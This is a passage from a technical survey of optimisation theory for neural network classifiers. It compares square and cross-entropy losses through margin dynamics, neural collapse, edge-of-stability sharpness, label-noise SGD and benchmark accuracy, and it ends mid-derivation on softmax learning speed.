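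Inactive units cause a similar problem. In the two-unit ReLU network that ended at a poor KKT point, weight decay shrinks the inactive unit but does not turn it toward the data, so training under the exponential loss still ends at about half the best margin.

Wei and colleagues' margin result describes the global minimiser. They prove that training converges to this minimiser only for two-layer networks of infinite width, under a version of gradient descent with added noise.

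They also give an example where reaching it reduces the number of training examples needed. Inputs at $(\pm 1, 0)$ in the first two coordinates have label $+1$, inputs at $(0, \pm 1)$ have label $-1$, and the other $d-2$ coordinates are random signs. The two-layer ReLU network that minimises the weakly penalised logistic loss learns this task from a number of examples proportional to $d$, and four hidden units are enough. A network in the kernel regime needs on the order of $d^2$ examples, because its features cannot concentrate on the two coordinates that determine the label.

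### The scale of a network under the square loss

A group around Tomaso Poggio at MIT has tried to describe what training with the square loss reaches in deep ReLU networks. The fullest account is by Xu, Rangamani and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss*. They divide each layer's weight matrix by its Frobenius norm and collect the norms in one number, so that

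$$f(x) = \rho\, f_V(x),$$

where $f_V$ is the network with normalised layers and $\rho$ is now the product of the layer norms. Let $m_n = y_n f_V(x_n)$ be the normalised margin of example $n$. At zero square loss $\rho\, m_n = 1$, so every example has the same margin, $1/\rho$. Among interpolators, the one with the smallest $\rho$ therefore has the largest margin.

Let $\mu$ be the mean of the $m_n$ and $M$ the mean of their squares. With a penalty $\lambda\rho^2$, the loss averaged over the examples is

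$$\frac1N\sum_n (1 - \rho\, m_n)^2 + \lambda\rho^2 = 1 - 2\rho\mu + \rho^2 (M + \lambda),$$

and gradient flow changes the scale at the rate

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = 2\mu - 2\rho(M + \lambda).$$

The scale stops changing when

$$\rho = \frac{\mu}{M + \lambda}.$$

Putting this value back into the loss leaves a function of the normalised weights alone. With $\sigma^2 = M - \mu^2$, the variance of the margins, it is

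$$1 - \frac{\mu^2}{M+\lambda} = \frac{\sigma^2 + \lambda}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2 + \lambda} .$$

Without weight decay, the loss can reach zero whenever all the margins are equal, however small they are. With decay, the loss stays above zero even when the margins are equal, and larger margins make it lower, so decay favours interpolating solutions with large margins.

Xu and colleagues conclude that all the margins are exactly equal at the minimum with weight decay, assuming the network can give every example the largest possible margin at once. The linear example above violates this assumption. Its outputs on the two training inputs are 0.997 and 1.001, and its margins become equal only as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

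### Small and large starting weights

The equation for $\rho$ also suggests why the size of the starting weights matters. Suppose that training starts with a small $\rho$ and a positive mean margin. The first term of the equation then dominates, and $\rho$ grows. If the network classifies every example correctly and no normalised margin exceeds $m$, then $M \leq m\mu$, so without decay

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} \geq 2\mu\,(1 - \rho\, m),$$

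and growth continues at least until $\rho = 1/m$. No interpolator exists below some minimum scale $\rho_0$, which is 1 divided by the largest margin that the network can give to all examples at once. As $\rho$ rises from zero, the first interpolators it can meet are therefore those with the largest margins.

The scale $\rho$ may fall for a while during training. Together, the two formulas above give a loss of $1 - \rho\big(\mu + \tfrac12 \tfrac{d\rho}{dt}\big)$. Since gradient flow never raises the loss, the mean margin must rise while $\rho$ is falling, so $\rho$ cannot fall for long.

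Training that starts with $\rho$ well above $\rho_0$ reaches a different solution, because at a large scale there are many interpolators and one of them is probably close by. Xu and colleagues show how to construct some. Suppose the last layer's weights point along the features (the outputs of the layer before it) and the network fits the labels with $\rho = 500$. Turning the last layer by 60° halves every normalised output, so doubling $\rho$ to $1{,}000$ fits the labels again, with half the margin. Training that starts at a large scale can stop at such a solution after moving very little, much as in the kernel regime.

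Decay then pulls the weights along the set of interpolators toward smaller $\rho$, but it may not bring them to $\rho_0$. Training can get stuck where the edge of that set curves so that every short move along it increases $\rho$. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also assume that training converges and avoids other bad stopping points. Their theory therefore describes a tendency and does not prove convergence. It is consistent with the impossibility result for the square loss, which concerns training without a penalty. That result rules out expressing the implicit bias as a fixed function of the weights, but it does not rule out an effect of the starting scale.

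### Experiments on two classes of images

Xu and colleagues tested these ideas on two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with 10,000 training and 2,000 test images. Their network had four convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 3.5 million weights. They fixed the norm of every layer except the last and trained for 1,000 epochs on small batches, from several starting scales between 0.8 and 1.5. The largest normalised margins were about 0.002, so fitting the labels required a $\rho$ of about 500.

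| | Decay 0.001 | No decay |
|---|---|---|
| Margins at the end of training | Close to one value for all starting scales | Smaller, and different for each starting scale |
| Spread of margins within a run | About $10^{-4}$ | Almost none |
| Link between $1/\rho$ and test accuracy | Larger margin, lower accuracy ($R^2 = 0.94$, four scales) | None ($R^2 = 0.004$, five scales) |

The first two rows fit the theory. Without weight decay, each run reaches zero loss, where all the margins must equal $1/\rho$, and the starting scale determines $\rho$. With decay, the starting scale matters much less. Poggio and Liao saw the same contrast over a wider range, with starting norms of 0.1 and 5 for each layer, though from single runs.

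The third row does not support the usual reason for wanting a large margin. The negative link may mean little, because it rests on four points with small differences in margin, but nothing suggests that the gain in margin improved accuracy. Larger differences in margin did go with differences in test error. When Xu and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones, the margin fell and the test error rose as the share of random labels grew. Random labels would raise the test error in any case, so this is only weak evidence that the smaller margin caused the increase.

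The numbers do not all fit the formulas as printed. With $\mu = 0.002$, $M = 4 \times 10^{-6}$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, the equilibrium scale is 2 and the outputs are about 0.004, far from the labels. Poggio and Liao write the same equation with sums over the examples instead of means. For 10,000 examples, the summed version gives $\rho = 20/(0.04 + 0.001) \approx 488$ and outputs of 0.98. The networks trained with decay nearly fit their labels, so the decay strength in the experiments is probably on the scale of a summed loss.

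The model also simplifies ordinary training in two ways. First, it keeps the layers normalised through Lagrange multipliers, extra terms that hold each norm at 1. This is equivalent to weight normalisation, which trains the direction and length of the weights separately, but not to the more common batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of units using statistics of the data. Batch normalisation gives better results, and Xu and colleagues list the reason as an open puzzle. Second, the penalty applies only to the scale $\rho$, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises the squared norms of all the layers.

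### Neural collapse with weight decay

Equal margins are part of a wider pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020. When training continues after a network classifies all its training examples correctly, the features in its last hidden layer settle into a simple arrangement:

- The features of all training examples of a class merge into a single point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and are equally far apart. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(K-1)$, which for ten classes is an angle of 96°.
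- The last layer's weight vector for each class points along the mean of that class.

They called this neural collapse and first saw it under cross-entropy. It also appears under the square loss.

Most proofs use the unconstrained features model, which treats the feature vector of each training example as a free variable, as if the lower layers could produce any features. Training adjusts the last-layer matrix $W$ and the matrix $H$ whose columns are the features, with weight decay on both. The outputs are $WH$, so the model is a matrix factorisation whose loss depends on every entry of the product.

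Under both losses, the features within each class merge into a single vector at every global minimiser. If we hold $W$ fixed and replace every feature vector in a class by the class mean, the average loss over the class does not rise, because both losses are convex in the features. The sum of the squared norms falls unless the features were already equal.

The arrangement of the class means depends on the loss. Decay on $W$ and $H$ together acts as a penalty on the nuclear norm of $WH$. With one example per class, the square loss pulls the outputs toward the identity matrix, which has 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Its nuclear norm is $K$, and the smallest-norm features that produce it are orthogonal. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between an example's scores, so the network can subtract $1/K$ from every entry without changing the loss. This lowers the nuclear norm to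 $K-1$, and the class means form the evenly spread arrangement. Subtracting the common mean from orthogonal vectors of equal length gives the same arrangement, and with ten classes this shift reduces the squared norm by 10%.

The theorems agree with this calculation and add detail:

- Under cross-entropy with decay, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, prove that the evenly spread arrangements are the only global minimisers.
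- Under the square loss with decay, Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, prove that the class means are orthogonal if the last layer has no bias term. With a bias free of decay, the bias settles at $1/K$ for every class and the means are evenly spread, as under cross-entropy.
- Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss*, cover every strength of decay on the bias. If it is large, the arrangement lies between the two.

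In this model, training reaches a global minimiser. Zhu and colleagues prove for cross-entropy, and Zhou and colleagues for the square loss, that when there are more feature dimensions than classes, every stationary point that isn't a global minimiser is a saddle with a direction of downward curvature. Gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids such points. If the decay is too strong, however, the global minimiser has all weights zero. For the square loss with ten classes, 5,000 examples per class and equal decay on $W$ and $H$, this happens once each decay strength exceeds about 0.0014.

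The number of feature dimensions matters more for the square loss than for cross-entropy. With fewer than $K-1$ dimensions, the means of the $K$ classes cannot spread out evenly. When Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with features this narrow, the square loss did worse on both training and test data, while cross-entropy performed about the same at every width.

Neural collapse does not by itself imply good test accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained the network with three different optimisers, and all three runs reached neural collapse, but their test accuracies differed notably. Collapse also occurs when the labels are random.

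### Collapse in networks with real inputs

Models that treat the features as free variables ignore the inputs. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (Hong and Ling, 2024) accounts for them in ReLU networks with two or three layers, under both losses, with penalties on the last-layer weights and on the features. For a two-layer network, whether the global minimiser collapses depends on the dimension of the data and on how well separated the classes are, and extra width does not compensate for unfavourable data. For a three-layer network, the global minimiser collapses if the first layer is wide enough, but the test error can still be high when the classes overlap too much. Like Wei and colleagues' margin theorem, these results describe global minimisers and do not establish that training finds them.

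Xu and colleagues derive collapse in deep networks from the training steps themselves. With one example per batch, a step changes the normalised last layer $V_L$ in proportion to

$$(1 - \rho\, m_n)\,\big(h_n - f_V(x_n)\, V_L\big),$$

where $h_n$ is the feature vector of example $n$. If no single-example step moves the last layer, one of the two factors must be zero for every example. Without decay the first factor is zero, because the network fits the labels exactly, and the features can be anything that gives the right output. With decay the outputs stay slightly below the labels, so the second factor must vanish and every feature vector lies along $V_L$. If the margins are equal as well, the features of each class coincide.

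The journal version describes this proof as needing no extra assumption. The wording in the preprint, *Deep Classifiers trained with the Square Loss* (Xu, Rangamani and colleagues, 2022), is "under some assumptions", which is more accurate. Zhou and colleagues point out that the proof covers only solutions whose margins are all equal. Another result in the journal paper casts doubt on the premise that the weights settle during training. If no small batch moved the weights, every weight matrix would have rank at most 2, which Xu and colleagues consider incompatible with fitting ordinary data. In practice, the weights keep fluctuating in small-batch training with decay, and the features nearly but not exactly merge. The spread of about 5% in the margins of the two-class experiment is consistent with this.

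### Neural collapse without decay

Without the penalty, the square loss has infinitely many zero-loss solutions that have not collapsed. If $W = (1, 0)$, two examples of the same class with features $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$ both get output 1. Gradient flow does not bring them together. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the features of two examples of one class. Their labels are the same, so up to a constant factor

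$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = -W^\top W \delta .$$

The part of $\delta$ that $W$ maps to zero does not change. With 512 feature dimensions and ten classes, $W$ has ten rows, so at any moment $\delta$ is not changing in at least 502 dimensions. According to Tirer and Bruna, gradient descent from a random initialization typically ends at a solution that has not collapsed. With a very small initialization, the lack of collapse is hard to see because the differences were tiny to begin with.

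Under cross-entropy, the feature gradients also lie in the span of the rows of $W$, so the same differences persist. But the features grow without limit, and the differences become negligible relative to them, as the third weight does in the linear example.

In the unconstrained features model, the global optimum of the max-margin problem is the collapsed solution, but the problem also has saddles, which the general margin theorem does not exclude. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, give the first proof that gradient flow on multi-class cross-entropy reaches neural collapse without weight decay. They assume that the number of classes is a power of two, with equally many examples in each class, and build the starting matrices from a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of $+1$s and $-1$s with orthogonal rows. The singular vectors of $W$ and $H$ then stay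 fixed, and only $K-1$ singular values of the output matrix evolve, with collapse occurring when they are all equal.

Four classes show the mechanism. There are three singular values $a_1, a_2, a_3$, and after rescaling, the correct score exceeds the three wrong ones by $2(a_1+a_2)$, $2(a_1+a_3)$ and $2(a_2+a_3)$. The relative growth rate of $a_1$ minus that of $a_2$ is proportional to

$$e^{-2(a_1 + a_3)} - e^{-2(a_2 + a_3)},$$

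which is positive whenever $a_1 < a_2$. The smaller singular value always catches up in relative terms.

With eight or more classes, the path to collapse can be less direct. Garrod and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between equal singular values and the actual ones (scaled to sum to 1) falls throughout training, but the squared distance to collapse can rise first. In their example with eight classes, four singular values start at 1 and three at 0.001. The large ones first approach an unequal arrangement that would be stable if the small ones were zero, and training can stay near it for a long time. Progress slows further as the scores grow, because the gradient shrinks exponentially with their size. Under the square loss, the singular values evolve independently from a comparable start, each along an S-shaped curve toward a finite value, and neither the detours nor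 this slowdown occurs.

Such detours are probably rare in ordinary runs. Garrod and colleagues show that when a wide layer is trained from a small random start, the outputs first move toward the evenly spread arrangement. In their simulations with four classes, small random starts followed nearly the same course as the Hadamard start, although the convergence proof covers only the Hadamard start.

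## Finite step sizes and flat minima

Most of the results so far assume gradient flow, or steps small enough to approximate it. Real training uses a finite step size $h$, and training with a large $h$ cannot settle into a narrow valley of the loss. The width of the valleys at zero loss depends on the loss function.

### The 2/h rule

Take a loss with a single weight $x$ and a constant second derivative $s$, so that the loss is $\frac{s}{2}(x - x_*)^2$. One step of gradient descent gives

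$$x_{t+1} - x_* = (1 - hs)(x_t - x_*).$$

The error shrinks if $s < 2/h$. If $s > 2/h$, the factor is below $-1$, and the weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other, landing farther away each time. With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian, and the same calculation applies separately along each of its eigenvectors. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, call the largest eigenvalue the sharpness. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the sharpness there is at most $2/h$. Momentum with parameter $\beta$ raises the limit to $2(1+\beta)/h$.

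In a linear model with the square loss, the Hessian is the same at all weights, so the step size determines whether training converges but not which interpolator it reaches. In a network, interpolators can differ in sharpness.

### Two weights under the square loss

Let the output be the product of two weights, $f = ab$, with target 1 and loss $\frac12(ab-1)^2$. Every point on the curve $ab = 1$ has zero loss, and the Hessian there is

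$$\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and $a^2 + b^2$. The sharpness is 2 at $(1,1)$ and 9.1 at $(3, \tfrac13)$. A step size of 0.5 sets the limit at 4, so gradient descent can settle at $(1,1)$ but not at $(3,\tfrac13)$.

Suppose training starts at $(2.4, 0.4)$, where the output is 0.96. Gradient flow would stop almost at once, at $(2.40, 0.42)$, where the sharpness is 5.9. Gradient descent with $h = 0.5$ instead takes the output through 1.08, 0.84, 1.30, 0.40, 2.08, −0.80 and 2.01 before settling at 1. The loss rises from 0.0008 to 1.6 along the way. After 11 steps the weights are at $(1.12, 0.89)$, where the sharpness is 2.05.

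The weights become balanced because each step multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by

$$1 - h^2(ab-1)^2 .$$

This factor has no effect in the limit of small steps, so gradient flow keeps the imbalance constant. During the oscillation the error $ab - 1$ is large, so the imbalance falls quickly, here from 5.6 to 0.45. But from $(3, 0.3)$ the same step size makes the weights diverge.

The final sharpness of 2.05 is far below the limit of 4. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that such a gap is common in matrix factorisation and two-layer networks, while deep networks tend to end just below the limit.

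Cohen and colleagues measured this in deep networks trained with full-batch gradient descent. The sharpness rose during training until it reached $2/h$, then stayed at or slightly above it. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell in the long run. They named this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness rose again to the new limit. Using steps small enough to stay below the limit is impractical because the sharpness can become very large. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, it rose from 6.3 to 2,228 under gradient flow, so staying below the limit throughout would require a step size under 0.0009.

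### The same two weights under the logistic loss

For any loss $\ell$ and a network with outputs $f_n$, the Hessian is

$$\frac1N \sum_n \Big[ \ell''(f_n)\, \nabla f_n \nabla f_n^\top + \ell'(f_n)\, \nabla^2 f_n \Big].$$

Under the square loss (with the factor of one half), $\ell'' = 1$ everywhere and $\ell' = 0$ at an interpolator. The sharpness at zero loss therefore depends only on the gradients of the outputs, and it is positive unless they all vanish. Under the logistic loss, $\ell'' = p(1-p)$, where $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Both $\ell'$ and $\ell''$ decay like $e^{-z}$ as the margin $z$ grows.

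For $f = ab$ with label $+1$, the sharpness at large outputs is approximately $p(1-p)(a^2 + b^2)$. The table gives exact values for balanced weights and for weights with the same imbalance as $(3, \tfrac13)$.

| Output $ab$ | Sharpness, $a = b$ | Sharpness, $a^2 - b^2 = 8.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 |

With $h = 0.5$ the stability limit is 4, and the sharpness in both columns stays well below it. At an output of 10, even a step size of 2,000 would be stable. So the step size does not exclude any limiting direction of the weights, but it can still change the path. If training starts at $(10, 0.1)$, the sharpness is about 20, and the first step overshoots, raising the output from 1 to 14. Under the logistic loss, this puts the weights in a flat region on the correct side, and the output keeps growing from there.

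Cohen and colleagues found the same contrast in their networks. Under cross-entropy, the sharpness dropped at the end of training because $p(1-p)$ shrank faster than the gradients of the outputs grew.

### Smooth functions under the square loss

Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, worked out what the $2/h$ rule means for the function that a network computes. Their networks have a single input number, one hidden layer of ReLU units and bias terms. Such a network computes a line with kinks, and $|f''|$ is a spike at each kink whose size is the change in slope. A hidden unit with incoming weight $a$ and outgoing weight $b$ makes a kink of size $|ab|$. As in the two-weight model, where $a^2 + b^2 \geq 2|ab|$, a larger kink forces a larger sharpness, however the network divides it between the two weights. They prove that every interpolator with no kink exactly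 at a training input has

$$\text{sharpness} \geq 1 + 2\int |f''(x)|\, g(x)\, dx, \qquad \text{so stability requires} \quad \int |f''(x)|\, g(x)\, dx \leq \frac1h - \frac12 .$$

The weight $g$ is largest in the middle of the data and falls to zero at the outermost inputs. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, it is 0.14 at the centre and 0.0013 at 0.8, so a kink at 0.8 counts about a hundredth as much as one at the centre. If all the kinks lie near the centre, their total change in slope is at most about 68 for $h = 0.1$ and 3.6 for $h = 1$.

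The bound holds for every starting point, unlike the small-step results for the square loss. In one experiment, Mulayoff and colleagues tripled the step size when training was close to an interpolator. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different, smoother interpolator.

With noisy labels, a large enough step size $h$ can rule out interpolation. Suppose the $n$ inputs are evenly spaced, about $1/n$ apart, and the labels are pure noise of size $\sigma$. An interpolator then has slopes of order $\sigma n$ that change at nearly every input, so its roughness is of order $\sigma n^2$. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* that no interpolator is stable here unless $h$ is at most of order $1/(\sigma n^2)$, however wide the network is.

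Qiao and colleagues then extend the roughness bound to solutions that do not fit the labels exactly. It follows that stable solutions cannot overfit, because the gap between their training and test error goes to zero as $n$ grows, except near the edges of the data. If the network also fits the training data at least as well as the true function does, its squared error falls like $n^{-4/5}$ up to logarithmic factors, close to the best possible rate. Networks in the kernel regime cannot do better than $n^{-2/3}$ in the worst case. Qiao and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent reaches such a solution, but it did in their simulations.

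The guarantee is much weaker for inputs with many dimensions. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* proves that flat solutions still generalise, but at rates that get exponentially worse as the dimension grows. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a function that no stable network with one hidden layer can approximate well unless the step size goes to zero. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* finds two-layer ReLU networks that are as flat as possible and still generalise badly. So the result for one-dimensional inputs is probably the most favourable case.

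### Flat solutions that overfit under the logistic loss

Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, show that the guarantee fails for the logistic loss. Take $n$ evenly spaced inputs with any labels at all, and a network whose output is $+\gamma$ or $-\gamma$ at each input, always on the correct side. They prove that some choice of weights gives this function a sharpness of at most a constant times

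$$(n^2 \gamma + 1)\, e^{-\gamma}.$$

The factor $n^2$ comes from fitting noise, as under the square loss, but the exponential outweighs it when $\gamma$ is large. For 100 examples and $\gamma = 20$, the expression is about 0.0004. A network that memorises random labels can therefore be stable at any step size if its predictions are confident enough.

Their positive results concern inputs on which the network is unsure. If $n_\gamma$ training examples have outputs between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, the roughness of the function between the outermost of these examples is at most of order

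$$\frac{n}{n_\gamma}\, e^{\gamma} \left(\frac1h + \text{training loss}\right)$$

for inputs in a fixed range. This gives nothing when the network is confident everywhere, which is the case in the counterexample. To exclude such networks, Qiao and Wang assume that the learned function already approaches the true one as $n$ grows, at any rate, however slow. A parameter norm that grows more slowly than $n$ is enough, if the training loss is also no higher than that of the true function. Flatness then improves the slow rate to about $n^{-2/5}$ in excess logistic loss, which is near-optimal, but only between the outermost regions where the true function is itself uncertain.

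In practice, the result of gradient descent seems to depend on the amount of data and the initialization. With 80 to 400 noisy examples, 400 hidden units and a random initialization, it settled at finite functions, which were smoother for larger steps and overfitted for small ones. With 10 examples labelled by coin flips, 20 hidden units and a step size of 1, it fitted all the labels, and the sharpness fell toward 0 instead of staying near 2. When Qiao and Wang started a network with confident, correct outputs on 80 noisy examples, training slowly made it more confident.

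Networks trained with the logistic loss can also become simple without a finite step size. Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022) prove that, when a network with $r$ units generates the labels without noise, gradient flow converges in direction to a function whose number of linear pieces is at most proportional to $r$. This result assumes noiseless labels, so it does not conflict with the counterexample.

### Logistic regression with large steps

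For linear classifiers, the theorem of Soudry and colleagues requires a small enough step size. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge of Stability* (Wu, Braverman and Lee, 2023) removes this requirement for separable data that meet a mild non-degeneracy condition. With any constant step size, gradient descent brings the logistic loss to zero and turns the weights toward the max-margin direction at the same rates as with small steps, even if the loss oscillates at first. The part of the weights perpendicular to that direction converges to a limit that does not depend on the step size.

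The exponential loss does not have this property, although with small steps the two losses behave alike. Wu and colleagues use two inputs, $(\gamma, 1)$ and $(\gamma, -1)$, both with label $+1$ and with $\gamma$ below $\tfrac14$. The max-margin direction is $(1, 0)$, so the second weight should become negligible. With $\gamma = 0.2$, a step size of 4 and starting weights $(0, 1)$, the second weight takes these values:

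| Step | Exponential loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −8.4 | −0.85 |
| 2 | about 10,900 | 0.74 |

Under the exponential loss, the overshoot misclassifies one input, which produces a very large gradient and a larger overshoot in the other direction. The gradient of the logistic loss never exceeds the length of the input, however wrong the output is, so the oscillation stays bounded while the first weight grows. This practical advantage of the logistic loss does not appear in the small-step theory.

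The data must be separable. If they are not, the logistic loss has a minimum at finite weights with positive curvature, and the $2/h$ rule applies again. Wu and colleagues cite a result that training then diverges when the step size is large enough.

Later work has mostly studied convergence speed. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) extends the advantage of large steps to training with an explicit penalty. *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (2026) and *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) study the exact limits on that speed, the second by bounding how long the unstable early phase lasts.

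### Label noise

A fixed step size excludes interpolators above a certain sharpness but does not bias training toward any of those below it. Adding noise to the labels introduces such a bias. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* analyses a version in which each step of SGD adds a fresh random $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ to every label in the batch before computing the gradient.

At an interpolator under the square loss, every example has zero error, so ordinary small-batch SGD gets a zero gradient from every batch and stops. With noisy labels the weights keep moving. Most of this movement is a jitter around the zero-loss set. The loss is steeper on the sharper side of the jitter, so on average the weights drift toward flatter interpolators. Over long times they follow gradient descent on $\mathcal L + \lambda R$, with

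$$\lambda = \frac{h\sigma^2}{B}, \qquad R = -\frac{1}{2h} \sum_i \log\Big(1 - \frac{h s_i}{2}\Big),$$

where $B$ is the batch size and the $s_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. For small steps $R$ is a quarter of the sum of the eigenvalues. As the sharpness approaches $2/h$, $R$ goes to infinity and the largest eigenvalue dominates. The theorem guarantees that training comes close to a stationary point of this penalised loss, though not necessarily its minimum.

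In the two-weight model, a step size of 0.1 sets the stability limit at 20, so $(3, \tfrac13)$ is a stable interpolator. Gradient descent without noise stays there. With label noise of size $\sigma = 0.1$, the weights move toward $(1,1)$, and the imbalance $a^2 - b^2$ halves in about 3,800 steps at first and about 6,200 steps near the end.

Label noise can also replace a small initialization. In a two-layer diagonal network, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues at zero loss is a weighted sum of the $u_i^2 + v_i^2$. For given weights $w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$, the smallest possible value of $u_i^2 + v_i^2$ is $|w_i|$, so the flattest interpolator is the one with the smallest weighted $\ell_1$ norm. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* credits HaoChen and colleagues with a proof that label noise recovers sparse solutions in such a model, with less sensitivity to the starting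 point.

For classification, the noise flips each label with some probability $q$. The expected logistic loss on one example is then

$$(1-q)\log(1+e^{-z}) + q \log(1+e^{z}),$$

which has its minimum at $z = \log\frac{1-q}{q}$, with second derivative $q(1-q)$. With $q = 0.2$ these are 1.39 and 0.16. Flipping labels therefore gives the logistic loss a finite minimum with fixed curvature, and both the $2/h$ rule and the drift toward flat solutions apply to it, as they do under the square loss.

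The experiments used this version with cross-entropy and a flip probability of 0.2 to train ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They started from the full-batch and adversarial solutions, which had test accuracies of 76% and 48%. Label noise raised the first to the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second to within one percentage point of it. Test accuracy rose as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues fell, but this is a correlation within a few runs, and the counterexamples above show that flatness does not guarantee good test accuracy.

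## Accuracy of the two losses on standard benchmarks

The theory gives several reasons why the two losses should select different networks, but it rarely predicts which network will classify new examples better. By 2020 cross-entropy was the default loss for classification, though little experimental evidence supported that choice. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared it with the square loss on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision.

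The experiments took each network's settings from published work that had tuned them for cross-entropy. The square-loss runs used a different learning rate, left out the final softmax, and rescaled the loss on most tasks with 42 or more classes. Each result is an average over five random starts. Training stopped once validation accuracy had not improved for five epochs. In a second comparison, the square-loss networks were trained for only as many epochs as cross-entropy had used.

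The square loss did as well as cross-entropy or better on 22 of the 28 tasks. The table gives some of the results.

| Task and network | Classes | Square loss | Cross-entropy | Square loss, same epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases), LSTM+CNN, accuracy | 2 | 73.2% | 69.4% | 72.5% |
| MRPC, BERT, accuracy | 2 | 83.8% | 82.1% | 83.6% |
| enwik8 (Wikipedia text), Transformer-XL, accuracy | 204 | 76.7% | 77.5% | 76.7% |
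| Librispeech (speech), VGG+BLSTM, word error | 1,000 | 9.8% | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| Librispeech, Transformer, word error | 1,000 | 9.4% | 9.2% | 9.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, accuracy | 1,000 | 76.2% | 76.1% | 76.0% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet, accuracy | 1,000 | 74.6% | 77.0% | 74.6% |

The count of 22 overstates the square loss's lead, because five of those results are ties to the printed decimal and six are wins by 0.1 percentage points. A few gaps are clearly real. The 3.8-point gap on MRPC is about ten times the standard deviation between runs, though MRPC has only 3,700 training examples. Cross-entropy's 2.4-point lead with EfficientNet is even larger relative to that variation. The borrowed settings favour cross-entropy, but the square loss benefited from an adjusted learning rate and, on some tasks, two extra constants.

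### Why many classes slow the square loss

For an example of class $c$, the plain square loss with $C$ classes is

$$\frac1C\Big[(f_c - 1)^2 + \sum_{i\neq c} f_i^2\Big].$$

With 1,000 classes and all outputs at zero, the slope of the square loss with respect to the correct output is −0.002, compared with about −1 for cross-entropy with equal scores. A larger learning rate can make up for the factor $1/C$, but it doesn't change the balance between the correct output's error and the wrong outputs' errors. Errors of only 0.03 in each of the 999 wrong outputs add 0.9 to the sum of squared errors, almost as much as leaving the correct output at zero, which adds 1. Keeping every output small can therefore keep the loss low while the network is still learning.

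Hui and Belkin's rescaled loss is

$$\frac1C\Big[k\,(f_c - M)^2 + \sum_{i\neq c} f_i^2\Big],$$

with $k = 15$ and $M = 30$ for ImageNet and Librispeech. The slope at zero is then $-2kM/C = -0.9$, close to that of cross-entropy. The constant $k$, which they took from earlier work by Demirkaya and colleagues, makes the correct output count 15 times as much as each wrong one.

In a linear model trained from zero to zero loss, neither constant changes the classifier. In a deeper network, $M$ can affect which interpolator training reaches. For a homogeneous network with $L$ layers under gradient flow, multiplying the labels by $M$ has the same effect on the final classifier as dividing the starting weights by $M^{1/L}$. In a two-layer diagonal network, $M = 30$ is equivalent to a starting scale $\alpha$ about 5.5 times smaller, which moves the solution toward the interpolator with the smallest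 $\ell_1$ norm. Batch normalisation breaks this exact equivalence, but rescaling can still affect the solution as well as the training speed.

Hui and Belkin did not rescale the square loss for enwik8, despite its 204 classes, and it is one of the few tasks where cross-entropy did better. Rescaling might have eliminated the difference. On the tasks with 1,000 classes, the square loss sometimes needed more epochs even with rescaling, which is why its advantage on Librispeech shrinks in the last column.

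### The softmax and the speed of learning

Hui and Belkin removed the softmax because it seemed to hinder training with the square loss. Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, give a model in which it does. A linear classifier starts from zero weights and learns $K$ classes by gradient flow. In the simplest version, each class is a single input, all the inputs are perpendicular, and class $i$ makes up a share $\pi_i$ of the data. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class $i$ on its own input. It starts at $1/K$ and grows as

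$$\text{cross-entropy: } \frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\pi_i\, p(1-p)^2, \qquad \text{square loss after softmax: } \frac{dp}{dt} = \Big(\frac{K}{K-1}\Big)^2 \pi_i\, p^2(1-p)^3 .$$

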